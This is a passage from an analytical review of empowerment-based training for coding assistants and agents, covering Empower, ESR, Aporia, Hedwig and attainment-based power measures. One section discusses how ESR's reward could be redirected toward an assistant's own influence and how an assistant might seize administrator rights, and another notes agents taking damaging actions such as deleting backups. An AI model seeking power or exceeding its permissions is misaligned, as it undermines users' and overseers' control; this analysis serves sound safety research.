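Several works suggest how often this could happen. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) studied watermarks that mark only the high-entropy (more uncertain) tokens in computer-written code. As the entropy threshold rose, names grew from 26% to 63% of the tokens above it, while Python's reserved words, such as "if" and "while", grew only from 12% to 20%. A large share of uncertain tokens therefore probably involve wording more than logic, although some names do affect the logic, since using the wrong existing variable can break a program.

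Results differ for hardware code. *EARL* (2025) found that more than 80% of tokens in code describing digital circuits had an entropy below 0.15. The few highly uncertain tokens tended to control the circuit's logic or timing. A 2026 thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, cites earlier work that found entropy peaks at both meaningful variables and control-flow operators. The balance between the two probably depends on the programming language and the task.

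The same question comes up when language models reason in ordinary text. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) describes high-entropy tokens as "forks", because words such as "however" and "because" can send an argument in different directions. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. If code follows the same pattern, Empower would stop at most real decisions but also at many points where the choice is unimportant.

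The assistant can stop even when every token is highly predictable, because surprisal adds up across tokens. A token with a probability of 99% adds 0.0145 bits. A run of such tokens ends after 22 with η = 0.32, perhaps halfway through a block of routine code, and after 275 with η = 4.

These unnecessary stops do less harm than failing to stop at a real decision, because typing a variable name takes a programmer a few seconds, while accepting a wrong algorithm may waste an hour. The evidence on entropy is therefore stronger against the claim that Empower finds decision points than against using Empower.

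Replacing a token and seeing what changes would be a better test of whether it matters. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) does this for reasoning text by finding high-entropy tokens, swapping in alternatives, and generating new continuations to see whether the reasoning changes. This filters out near-synonyms such as "company" and "company's". For code, a developer could run the resulting programs and compare their outputs. That would bring Empower closer to measuring influence, but it would require generating many continuations per token instead of computing one probability.

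### Choosing the threshold

Ellis and colleagues used η = 0.32 with simulated programmers and η = 4 with real ones. They chose the higher value because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it. A limit of 4 bits lets the assistant pick one of ten equally likely options, which takes 3.32 bits. Most participants in the full study also preferred this assistant to an untrained one, but it was free to make some real choices for them, so the result can't show that people want an assistant to complete only the obvious.

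Zhu and colleagues offer a way to think about the right threshold. In their model, the assistant can either guess a token or leave a placeholder for the programmer to fill in. A correct guess costs the programmer nothing, a wrong guess costs C_wrong and a placeholder costs C_blank. Guessing is worse on average when the probability of the best guess is below

1 − C_blank / C_wrong.

If fixing an error takes four times as much effort as filling a blank, the assistant should leave a blank whenever its best guess is less than 75% likely to be correct. If fixing an error takes only 25% more effort, the threshold drops to 20%. A misleading calculation is harder to fix than a misspelled label, so a single threshold can't suit every part of a program.

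To test this, Zhu and colleagues replaced uncertain tokens with placeholders at various fixed thresholds and found no net benefit, because badly placed placeholders cancelled out the effort saved by good ones. They then trained models on records of programmers' edits to teach them where placeholders were useful, and this reduced the estimated editing effort. Empower uses its fixed threshold to choose training examples instead, and the fine-tuned assistant might learn something more flexible. Still, the result suggests that η may need to vary with the context.

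Placeholders also let an assistant continue past an uncertain token. It could complete the loop in the example as "for i in range(▢):", leaving the range blank, while Empower with η = 0.32 stops at the bracket. In an online test with 1.8 million interactions, programmers who received placeholders spent 31% less time reading and editing each suggestion, and made 37% fewer keystrokes and edits, than with a model that always guessed. The test doesn't show whether placeholders work better than stopping, but it does show that Empower's rule leaves out some useful text that comes after the first uncertain token.

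### What Empower doesn't measure

ESR and Empower share a motivation but train the assistant differently. ESR estimates how much the person's actions change later states and rewards the assistant for increasing that influence. Empower fine-tunes the assistant to copy text to which a language model assigned high probability, without estimating or maximizing the person's influence.

Suppose an assistant could write a helper function that would let the programmer build five new features. If the outcome was well chosen and the look-ahead was long enough, a reward like ESR's would credit the assistant for the influence the programmer gained. Empower would train the assistant to write the function only if it was predictable from the code so far. A closing bracket is also predictable, but it gives the programmer almost no new options.

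An assistant trying to maximize the entropy of the programmer's next token directly could start a comment, because almost any word might come next. It could also make an important decision itself to reach a point with even more options. Empower avoids both problems because its training examples contain only text from real documents and η limits how much of the programmer's choice each example takes over. These restrictions probably make it safer than an assistant that maximizes entropy directly.

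Empower tests a policy of completing predictable text and leaving the rest to the person, so its success or failure is only weak evidence about whether assistants should maximize people's influence.

### Assistants that run for hours

Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to agents that act on a person's behalf. Such an agent would automatically take an action when it predicted that the person was almost certain to take it. A developer would need a model that predicts people's actions instead of their text.

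The budget becomes a problem in long tasks. If each action has a 95% chance of being what the person would have done, it uses 0.074 bits of the budget. With η = 0.32, the agent would have to hand back control after 4 actions, and with η = 4 after 54. Renewing the budget after every action would let the agent run for hours, but small departures would accumulate, and after 1,000 actions there would be almost no chance that the person would have made all the same choices.

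An agent that keeps handing back control reintroduces the interruptions that Empower was meant to avoid. People often delegate long tasks because they don't want to make every choice, or don't know what the steps are. In those cases, predicting what the person would do next is a poor way to decide what the agent should do.

Predictability also doesn't reflect how serious an action is. A programmer can reject a suggestion before it has any effect, but an agent's action takes effect at once. Saving a file and deleting last month's backup might be equally predictable, yet only the deletion could destroy something the person later needs. To distinguish them, the objective would have to include later steps, which setting γ to 0 excludes. ESR's poor results when only the current step counted also suggest that an assistant needs to plan ahead to help.

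A long-running agent might instead return control to the person only when their choice would change something important. Developers could look for these moments by simulating each option, as *Reasoning Pattern Matters* does for tokens. This would take a lot of compute and require a good model of the environment, but it would measure what the person could lose.

### Agents that empower themselves

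Ellis and colleagues warn that someone could train an assistant to increase its own empowerment, which would create a general power-seeking agent. They say their methods don't carry this risk because they focus on collaboration between people and AI. This is fairly convincing for Empower, because its training contains no measure of influence that a developer could redirect. Reversing its rule would produce an annoying assistant that writes the uncertain parts of a program and leaves the routine parts to the programmer, but not one that seeks power in general.

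ESR would be much easier to redirect. Its reward compares a score that includes the person's action with one that leaves it out. If a developer left out the assistant's action instead, the same training loop would reward the assistant for increasing its own influence.

*What/who would you like to become in a thousand subjective years?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, contrasts a fully selfish agent, which gathers knowledge, wealth and power for itself, with a fully altruistic one, which helps others gain them. In practice, the two aims can overlap. An assistant that obtains administrator rights and then carries out every instruction gives its user much more influence over the system, so an objective based on the user's empowerment could reward it for obtaining those rights. The user keeps that influence only as long as the assistant keeps following instructions.

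## Testing an empowerment-trained coding assistant

Ellis and colleagues tested Empower first with simulated programmers and then with 18 people. The simulated programmers solved about twice as many problems with Empower as with assistants given ordinary fine-tuning, and 14 of the 18 people preferred it to an untrained assistant. Neither test measured how much the programmer influenced the finished program, or whether programmers do better with Empower than with no assistant.

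### The simulated test

Ellis and colleagues trained three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B) as assistants on the Codeforces solutions. A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, then acted as the programmer on programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection.

Only the simulated programmer sees the problem statement. In each round, the assistant sees the code so far and suggests a continuation. The programmer writes out its reasoning about the suggestion, then accepts it, rejects it or declares the program finished. If the program isn't finished, the programmer adds up to 10 tokens of its own. A problem can take at most 50 rounds, and a program counts as a success only if it passes all the test cases.

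The baselines differ in training and in the length of their suggestions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained SFT-20 and SFT-10 to write the next 20 and 10 tokens of the solution, respectively, however unpredictable those tokens were. SFT-RAND was trained on continuations of random length, from 1 to 30 tokens. Base is the model without fine-tuning, and Base-10 is the same model with its suggestions limited to 10 tokens.

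Ellis and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Programmer | Assistant | Empower | SFT-20 | SFT-10 | Base-10 | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
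| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 15.2 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 17.4 | 16.1 |

Empower came first in all six pairings. The standard errors are 1 to 2 percentage points, so most of its leads are much too large to be due to chance. The exception is Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.3-70B, where Empower beat short untrained suggestions by only 2 points.

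Ellis and colleagues report 554 problems, but there were probably 454. All but one of the reported pass rates correspond to a whole number of successes out of 454, while several, including 17.6%, don't for 554. The standard errors also fit 454. If there were 454 problems, Gemma solved 80 with the Empower version of Llama-3.1-8B, 32 with SFT-20 and 29 with the untrained model.

The project page by Ellis and colleagues reports an average gain of 192% over "an SFT baseline", but the tables don't support this figure. With Gemma as the programmer, the three assistants' gains over SFT-20 were 151%, 107% and 93%, an average of 117%. The average for every other combination of programmer and SFT baseline is between 88% and 110%. The closest single result to 192% is the 191% gain over SFT-20 for Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer. Ellis and colleagues left the 192% out of their 2026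 conference abstract.

Even a doubling is a large effect, and the baselines give some idea of its cause. SFT-RAND, which Ellis and colleagues tested only with Llama-3.3-70B, solved 11% to 16% of the problems, about as many as the fixed-length versions, so varying the length of the suggestions doesn't help by itself. Stopping at the right place seems to matter, as they intended.

### Effort and acceptance

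The pass rate ignores how much work the programmer had to do. Ellis and colleagues therefore also calculate a discounted pass rate. A failed program scores 0, and a correct one scores

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written),

where the tokens read are in the assistant's suggestions and the tokens written are the programmer's own. If the programmer reads 300 tokens and writes 200, the exponent is 30 + 100 = 130, and the score is 0.999^130, or 0.88. Reading 600 tokens and writing 100 would score 0.90, because the formula treats writing one token as being as hard as reading five. Ellis and colleagues chose these weights because writing code is often harder than checking it, but they did not measure the effort of either.

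Empower also had the highest discounted pass rate in every pairing. For Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma, it scored 0.150, against 0.057 for Base-10. This lead comes entirely from solving more problems. The average score of a solved problem, which is the discounted rate divided by the ordinary pass rate, was 0.85 for Empower and 0.89 for Base-10. Base-10 was slightly ahead on this average in all six pairings, so each solved problem took a little more reading and writing with Empower, possibly because it also helped to solve problems that needed longer programs.

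Acceptance rate was a poor measure of which assistant was more useful. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 54% to 60% of Base-10's suggestions but only 32% to 49% of Empower's, although it solved more problems with Empower. A short suggestion is less likely to contain an obvious mistake, and the instructions told the programmer not to reject suggestions for being short. With Gemma as the programmer, Empower had the highest acceptance rate, at 63% to 67%. The project page's statement that Empower beats every baseline on acceptance is true for Gemma but not for Llama-3.3-70B.

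### Limits of the simulation

The results don't include the programmer working alone. This is a serious omission because a bad assistant can make a programmer perform worse, and without that baseline we can't tell whether these assistants helped. If Gemma could solve 25% of the problems by itself under the same rules, all the assistants would have been harmful, and Empower only the least harmful. If it could solve only 5%, Empower would have helped a lot.

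The simulated programmer also can't change code that is already in the file, so accepting one wrong line can ruin the program. A person would just delete the line. This rule probably makes Empower's cautious suggestions more useful than they would be in an ordinary editor.

Empower also had the advantage of training on code by the programmer it would later assist. Gemma wrote the training solutions for the tests with Gemma, and Llama-3.3-70B wrote new ones for its own tests. The SFT baselines learned from the same solutions, so this doesn't make the comparison with them unfair. But it may have made the training text much more predictable than a stranger's code would be. A company that wanted to use Empower would have to train it on code by many people, and the resulting assistant might not suit a new user.

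Hiding the problem statement from the assistant also affects the results. SFT-20 learns to write 20 tokens even when the right ones depend on the hidden problem, so it learns to guess. Empower learns to stop at many of these points. The result is good evidence for stopping when the programmer has important information that the assistant lacks. It is weaker evidence for stopping when the assistant has read the task description.

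### The study with 18 programmers

The human study used an editor similar to GitHub Copilot, which displays suggestions as the programmer types. Each participant received a Python problem, which was to simulate either a player walking around a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with special keys that change the text typed after them. Participants first worked for up to 25 minutes without an assistant. They then worked on the same problem for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in a random order that the researchers could not see.

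Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower, and the other was Base-20, an untrained model whose suggestions could be at most 20 tokens long. Afterwards, participants had to rank one assistant above the other on each question. The results were:

| Measure | Empower | Base-20 | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 | 0.015 |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 11 | 7 | 0.240 |
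| Participants who had to delete its work less often | 17 | 1 | 0.00007 |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 | not given |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 | not given |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% | 0.0002 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 | 0.0118 |

The p-values for the rankings match one-sided tests, which test whether participants preferred Empower but not whether they preferred Base-20. A two-sided test would double the first two, to 0.031 and 0.48. The overall preference would still be significant at the usual 5% level, but its size is uncertain because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the share of programmers who would prefer Empower runs from 52% to 94%.

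The p-value for acceptance, 0.0002, matches a one-sided test that treats each of the nearly 10,000 suggestions as independent. But the suggestions came from only 18 people, and someone who accepts one suggestion may be more likely to accept the next, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence.

Although participants accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions, they accepted fewer in total. The averages imply that each participant accepted about 17 of 208 suggestions from Empower (8.08%) and 21 of 333 from Base-20 (6.18%). Empower's suggestions were also about half as long. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, each participant accepted about 730 characters from Empower and 1,690 from Base-20, then deleted 22% of Empower's text and 16% of Base-20's. These percentages are rough because accepted suggestions may well have been shorter than average. Still, they suggest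 that participants may have deleted fewer of Empower's characters only because its suggestions were shorter.

Participants may have liked Empower because it distracted them less. It showed each participant about 9,000 characters of suggestions, a third as many as Base-20 did. This would explain why they clearly preferred it but didn't clearly find its suggestions more relevant. Less distraction is a benefit, though a smaller one than giving people more control over their programs.

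Working on the same problem three times probably also favoured Empower. By the time participants started using the first assistant, they had spent up to 25 minutes on the problem and often knew what they wanted to write. An assistant that completes the obvious next few words is useful at that stage. A programmer who doesn't yet know how to solve a problem might prefer longer suggestions, even if many of them are wrong. Randomizing the order of the assistants doesn't correct for this, because both came after the unassisted attempt.

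### What the two tests leave open

The human study is a better test than the simulation in one respect, because it showed that an assistant trained on code written by a language model could still work well for people. But the threshold was 0.32 bits in the simulation and 4 bits in the human study, so the simulation is no evidence that the version people liked leads to more correct programs. The human study also doesn't show whether people would like the more cautious version used in the simulation.

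The study also compared a trained assistant with an untrained one, so some of the preference could come from fine-tuning on code, regardless of the rule that decides where the examples end. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely helped in the simulation, which is evidence against this explanation. But simulated programmers behaved very differently from real ones, accepting 32% or more of Empower's suggestions, while people accepted 8%. A useful additional baseline would be an untrained assistant that stops as soon as its own confidence falls below the threshold. If people liked it as much as Empower, the training would be unnecessary.

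Ellis and colleagues had participants run test cases but don't report how many finished, how long they took or how they did without an assistant. The unassisted attempt always came first, so it couldn't have been a fair comparison even if they had reported it. No other group appears to have published a replication.

Finally, a preference doesn't measure empowerment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that users tend to view potentially disempowering conversations favourably at the time, but rate them poorly when they appear to have acted on the results. Writing a function for a small contest problem carries little of this risk, but 15 minutes is too short to show whether an assistant leaves programmers with more or less influence over a project.

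### From autocomplete to coding agents

Both tests use autocomplete, which programmers still rely on at a huge scale. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of the code editor Cursor improved its autocomplete by learning from users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions, more than 400 million a day. They found that when to make a suggestion matters as much as what to suggest, which supports the general idea behind Empower.

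Many programmers now give a whole task to an agent, which reads the code, edits several files, runs commands and fixes errors. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, cite figures from 2025 showing that 84% of developers used AI tools and 47% used them daily. They worry that a request to an agent leaves out many details, and that the agent fills them in without telling anyone.

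This change makes Empower's tests less relevant. A programmer who writes a two-sentence request and reviews the result makes few choices about individual tokens, so the assistant has few such choices to predict or leave to the programmer. The programmer's influence depends on the request, the answers to the agent's questions, and the review. Acceptance rates are also harder to interpret, because a person may accept a change to ten files without reading most of it. In the simulated test, the programmer was a larger model than the assistant, and only the programmer was given the task. A current agent is given the task too, and may be better at programming than the person it works for.

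### Asking the programmer to decide

Aporia, a system by Kasibatla and colleagues, reveals an agent's hidden choices by asking the programmer about them. The programmer enters a goal, such as restricting who can see the papers submitted to a conference. Aporia then asks yes-or-no questions, five at a time, such as whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. It stores the answers in a list that the programmer can edit, and writes a set of tests for each answer. Once the programmer is satisfied with the list, an agent writes the code and runs the tests.

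Fourteen people each did two 25-minute tasks, one with Aporia and one with the coding agent Claude Code, both using the same model. The tasks were to add access rules to a conference website and to improve the way it assigned reviewers. Kasibatla and colleagues then asked participants to describe the rules in their finished programs without looking at the code, and compared the descriptions with what the code did.

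On average, 4.7% of the rules participants described were wrong with Aporia, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. For example, one participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the program let them open any paper's PDF. Participants described about as many rules with either system. They also reported similar mental effort and frustration, so the questions did not obviously make the work harder, although a study of 14 people could miss a moderate difference.

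Participants also made 2.99 times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. This result is less informative than the comparison of rules. Kasibatla and colleagues had to split Claude Code users' messages into separate decisions by hand, which they acknowledge involved some judgement. Every answer to Aporia's questions also counted as a decision, and one participant admitted to "just clicking yes" on some of them. A programmer who would say yes to anything gains no effective empowerment from answering.

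The comparison of rules comes closer to testing control than anything in the Empower studies, because people can't reliably control a program if they are mistaken about what it does. But it measures understanding rather than control, since someone could accurately describe a rule that the agent chose. The tasks were also open-ended and required many decisions. Kasibatla and colleagues don't claim that their approach suits small, well-defined jobs such as fixing a bug, and several participants said they would prefer an ordinary agent for quick edits.

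Empower stops when it is uncertain and lets the programmer write that part, while Aporia asks the programmer a question. Questions are more practical for an agent that works on a whole feature, since the programmer may not be writing any code. But the agent has to recognize which choices matter. Kasibatla and colleagues therefore let programmers add decisions of their own, though programmers can only add issues they have thought of.

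### Deciding when to ask

Another approach is to learn when a particular programmer wants to be consulted. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of their own code, but 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones.

The coding agent Hedwig learns from the programmer's past approvals and refusals. A simple statistical model scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, how risky that type of change is and how often the programmer has refused similar ones. Hedwig silently carries out actions that score above 0.90, carries out those between 0.20 and 0.90 but lists them in a summary, and asks before taking any that score below 0.20. Programmers can also set fixed rules, such as never changing a certain folder, which the learned scores can't override.

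Like Empower, Hedwig lets the assistant act when the person's response is predictable. Its advantage is that it learns from the person's own decisions instead of relying on a general language model. However, it doesn't yet account for whether a change can be undone, so it shares Empower's problem that a predictable action may also be damaging.

The evidence for Hedwig is much weaker than the evidence for Aporia. Shukla and colleagues invented a cautious and a permissive programmer, generated 20 past decisions for each, and ran Hedwig once on two small tasks with 11 changes in total. Claude Code did the same tasks with written instructions describing each programmer's preferences. Another language model judged that four changes needed approval from the cautious programmer and none needed approval from the permissive one. For the cautious programmer, Hedwig asked about all four changes and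 two others, while Claude Code asked about only two of the four. For the permissive programmer, Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did. Shukla and colleagues describe the evaluation as illustrative, and no real programmer took part.

One of the paper's results also raises doubts about what Hedwig learned. In a separate demonstration, the cautious programmer's refusals of risky types of change should have made Hedwig more likely to ask about such changes. But according to the paper's explanation of the numbers, the weight on the feature for risky types of change moved towards automatic approval for the cautious programmer and towards asking for the permissive one. Either the explanation reverses the sign or other features determined Hedwig's behaviour. A test with real programmers over several weeks would be more convincing than a test with either persona.

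### Measuring whether an agent responds

Wang and colleagues call for researchers to measure "steerability", meaning how well an agent exposes its important choices and responds when a person intervenes. They define it as the average similarity between the sequence of actions the agent takes after an intervention and the sequence it should have taken to follow that intervention. A second score compares the points where the agent offers a choice with those where an expert would.

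The first score differs from empowerment because it depends on what the person wanted. An agent that reliably did the opposite of every instruction would give its user plenty of empowerment, since each instruction would determine what happened next, but its steerability would be very low. The score's disadvantage is that someone has to supply the correct response to every intervention, and a similarity score could penalize an agent for following an instruction in another good way. Wang and colleagues propose the measure but report no agent's score on it.

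They also warn that language models simulating users tend to be too cooperative and too similar to one another. Empower's simulated programmers have both flaws, and the gap between their acceptance rates and those of real people shows how much these flaws can affect results.

A more direct test of influence would vary what the programmer wants and check whether the finished program changes. On the conference task, researchers could tell half the programmers that reviewers should see authors' names and the other half that the names should be hidden, and leave this detail out of the written task. If 90% of the finished programs in each group matched the programmer's preference, the preference and the program would share 0.53 bits of information, out of a possible 1. An agent that always hid the names would score 0, however often programmers accepted its work. The same test would work for autocomplete.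 Adding a group without an assistant would show whether the assistant had increased or reduced the programmers' influence.

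## Does more influence mean that people reach their goals?

Mutual information measures how much outcomes depend on what people want, but not whether people get it. If an agent in the conference-website test did the opposite of what the programmers wanted 90% of the time, their preferences and the finished programs would share 0.53 bits of information, the same amount as if the agent had followed their preferences 90% of the time.

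*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed an alternative measure to empowerment, based on goal attainment, the probability that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it. Heitzig and Potham revised the measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, proved that high attainment guarantees some influence, but even very high influence doesn't guarantee any attainment.

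### Counting the goals a person could reach

The measure needs a list of goals that the person might have. Each goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they wanted, such as every version of the conference website that hides authors' names from reviewers. The person's capability C(s, g) for goal g in state s follows three rules:

- If s already satisfies g, C(s, g) = 1.
- If the run is over and s doesn't satisfy g, C(s, g) = 0.
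- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′.

The average covers the case in which the person is pursuing g and the assistant acts without knowing the goal. With γ = 1, capability is the probability of reaching the goal. A lower γ gives less weight to goals that take longer to reach.

The person's power in state s, in bits, combines the capabilities for all the goals:

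W(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the goals and ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. Someone who is certain to reach whichever of four goals they choose has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each attempt works only half the time and ζ is 2, the four terms are 0.25 each and add up to 1, so the person has 0 bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for W from seven axioms. For example, relabelling the goals must not change a person's power, making any goal easier to reach must increase it, and adding an unreachable goal must leave it the same. Power must also add up across unrelated activities, which requires the logarithm. Someone with four options at work and four at home has 16 combinations, or 2 + 2 = 4 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 because, in a single choice, full control over k outcomes is then worth log₂ k bits and pure chance among them is worth −log₂ k. The axioms for capability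 allow several formulas, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

The most debatable axiom is a preference for reliability, which requires power to rise when capability shifts from a harder goal to an easier one. Suppose a person may have either of two goals and would reach each of them 50% of the time. If the assistant changes so that the person would reach the first goal 90% of the time and the second 10%, the sum for ζ = 2 rises from 0.50 to 0.82. The average success rate is still 50%, and a person who has the second goal is much worse off.

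To calculate W, an assistant needs the list of goals, a model of how the world responds to actions, and a model of how the person would act under each goal. It doesn't need to know which goal the person has. Calculating potential empowerment requires only the model of the world, and researchers can estimate effective empowerment from recordings alone.

When an assistant affects several people, the method combines their scores so that the least powerful count most. With the 2025 settings, no gain for someone who already has at least 1 bit can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options.

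The 2025 paper also tested the measure on a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The objective can therefore produce helpful behaviour, but a robot that maximized the person's potential empowerment would also have had a reason to open the door.

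### Why attainment implies influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect attainment and empowerment through goal revelation, which is how much the course of events tells an observer about which goal the person pursued. They prove that, for the same person, starting state and number of steps,

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ potential empowerment.

The floor comes from a guessing argument. Imagine an observer who sees what happens but doesn't know the goal, and who guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. If people reach their goals 90% of the time, the guess is right at least 90% of the time, so events must carry information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the error rate into bits. With N equally likely goals, of which people miss a share e on average, goal revelation is at least

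log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1).

Here h(e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the last term is the uncertainty about which other goal is correct if the guess is wrong. For four goals and a 10% failure rate, the floor is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits. The argument requires mutually exclusive goals, because otherwise an outcome could fit several guesses. It also requires people to do better than random guessing, because otherwise the floor is zero.

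Realised influence is the information that a person's actions carry about what happens next, added up over the run, given how the person actually behaves. Goal revelation cannot exceed realised influence, because the goal affects the world only through those actions. Realised influence can be greater than goal revelation when actions vary for reasons unrelated to the goal, as when someone idly clicks around a site. Potential empowerment is the maximum of realised influence over all ways of acting, so it is at least as high as realised influence.

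All four quantities can be equal, as they are on the page with two links that each work 90% of the time, where a person who wants one of the two pages has 0.531 bits on every measure. The power score W, which is not one of the four, can be higher than potential empowerment. With ζ = 1, it is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.848 bits in this example. Only the floor calculated from W has to stay below empowerment.

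### Seven useless switches

Potential empowerment can be high even when a person can't reach any of their goals. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person stands in a hub with four rooms around it and wants to be in one of them. The hub also has a board of seven switches that are unrelated to the person's goals. The assistant can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both, and the person has three steps.

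If the switches work, the person can flip any of the seven or wait. That gives 8 choices per step and 8³ = 512 sequences over three steps, so potential empowerment is 9 bits. But the doors stay shut, and the person never reaches a goal. Trying a door changes nothing, so we also can't infer from events which room the person wanted.

If the doors work, the person can enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hub. That gives 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits, and the person always reaches the room they want. An assistant that maximized potential empowerment would still choose the switches. Adding more switches or steps can widen the gap without limit.

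The result also holds under the 2005 definition of empowerment, which counts only the final state rather than whole histories. After three steps, the board can be in 64 different settings (6 bits), while the working doors lead to only five places (2.32 bits).

Software has many controls like these. For example, a programmer might be free to change every colour on a website while the assistant decides who can read the files.

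### A scrambled interface

Goal revelation can also be high when nobody reaches a goal, and it can exceed the floor from attainment. Suppose a person has two possible goals and a button for each. Each button works 90% of the time, and both produce the same error message when they fail. An observer who sees the result learns the goal (1 bit) in 90% of cases and learns nothing in the other 10%, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. The floor from attainment is only 0.53 bits, because it allows for failures that look like success at the other goal.

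Suppose someone swaps the wiring, and the person keeps pressing the same buttons. An observer who knows about the swap can still identify the goal 90% of the time, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. Attainment falls from 90% to zero, and so does the floor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this holds for any reshuffling in which every goal leads to the wrong result.

These are the scores for the two examples, in bits except for the last column:

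| Interface | Potential empowerment | Realised influence | Goal revelation | Goals attained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Doors work | 3.70 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Buttons as labelled | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Buttons swapped | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% |

A real person would soon notice that the two buttons were swapped and press the other one, restoring the 90% success rate. The example is more worrying for coding agents, whose users may not see that anything went wrong. For example, the Aporia participant who was mistaken about who could open the papers had no reason to change their instructions.

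### Potential and effective empowerment

The switchboard is a problem for potential empowerment but not necessarily for effective empowerment, the kind used with language models. If a person keeps trying the doors, they have no realized influence when only the switches work and 2 bits when the doors work. An assistant that maximized effective empowerment would therefore open the doors. This supports the argument in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that effective empowerment helps people reach the states they want rather than all states.

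Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that the switchboard result also applies to that method, but it does only if people use the switches. If a person gave up on the doors and flipped switches at random, their realised influence could reach 9 bits. An assistant that learned from such behaviour might keep the doors shut.

The swapped buttons are a problem for both kinds of empowerment, including EELMA's estimates of an agent's own influence, because neither depends on whether a result is the right one.

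Both examples are consistent with the theorem that effective empowerment sets a minimum for average reward, because the theorem's assumptions rule them out. It assumes that every state is equally likely to be a person's goal, so some people care about the switches. It also assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, so they tend to press the other button after the swap. The argument that influence helps people depends heavily on these assumptions, and a developer can't count on either when people use a complicated program.

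The bits in the proof also can't be compared directly with EELMA scores. Realised influence adds up information over a whole run, while Song and colleagues average it over single actions. With working doors, the person's first action carries 2 bits and the next two carry none, so the average is at most 0.67 bits per step, below the 2 bits of goal revelation. An EELMA score is therefore not an upper limit on how much a run reveals about the person's goal.

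### How often the measures disagree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed the two examples to make the measures disagree. To see what happens without such a design, they generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, a simulated person chose once among eight actions, each of which could lead to any of five outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always picked the action most likely to achieve the current goal.

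The ordering held in all 50,000 states, as the proof requires. On average, potential empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits. The average power score was 1.228 bits, which corresponds to reaching a goal about 47% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Randomness in the outcomes hid most of the information about the goal. The observer started with 2.32 bits of uncertainty, and 1.687 bits remained because different actions could have the same result. Another 0.138 bits remained because one action was sometimes the best choice for two goals.

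The simulation also compared how the measures ranked the 50 states in each environment, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.75 between potential empowerment and goal revelation, 0.62 between goal revelation and the floor, and 0.58 between potential empowerment and the floor. The floor rises whenever the power score W does, so τ is also 0.58 between potential empowerment and attainment-based power, which means that they put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order.

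Potential empowerment and goal revelation had the same best state in 57.8% of environments. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would have the same best state only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. Many of the disagreements were also minor, since the state with the highest goal revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for potential empowerment.

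As the paper points out, though, the random environments favoured agreement. Every outcome was a goal, so there were no useless switches, and the person always knew what each action did. Agreement also fell as the environments grew. The τ between potential empowerment and goal revelation was 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions, but 0.70 with eight outcomes and 12 actions. A real website has far more outcomes, most of which nobody wants.

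### A floor from interaction logs

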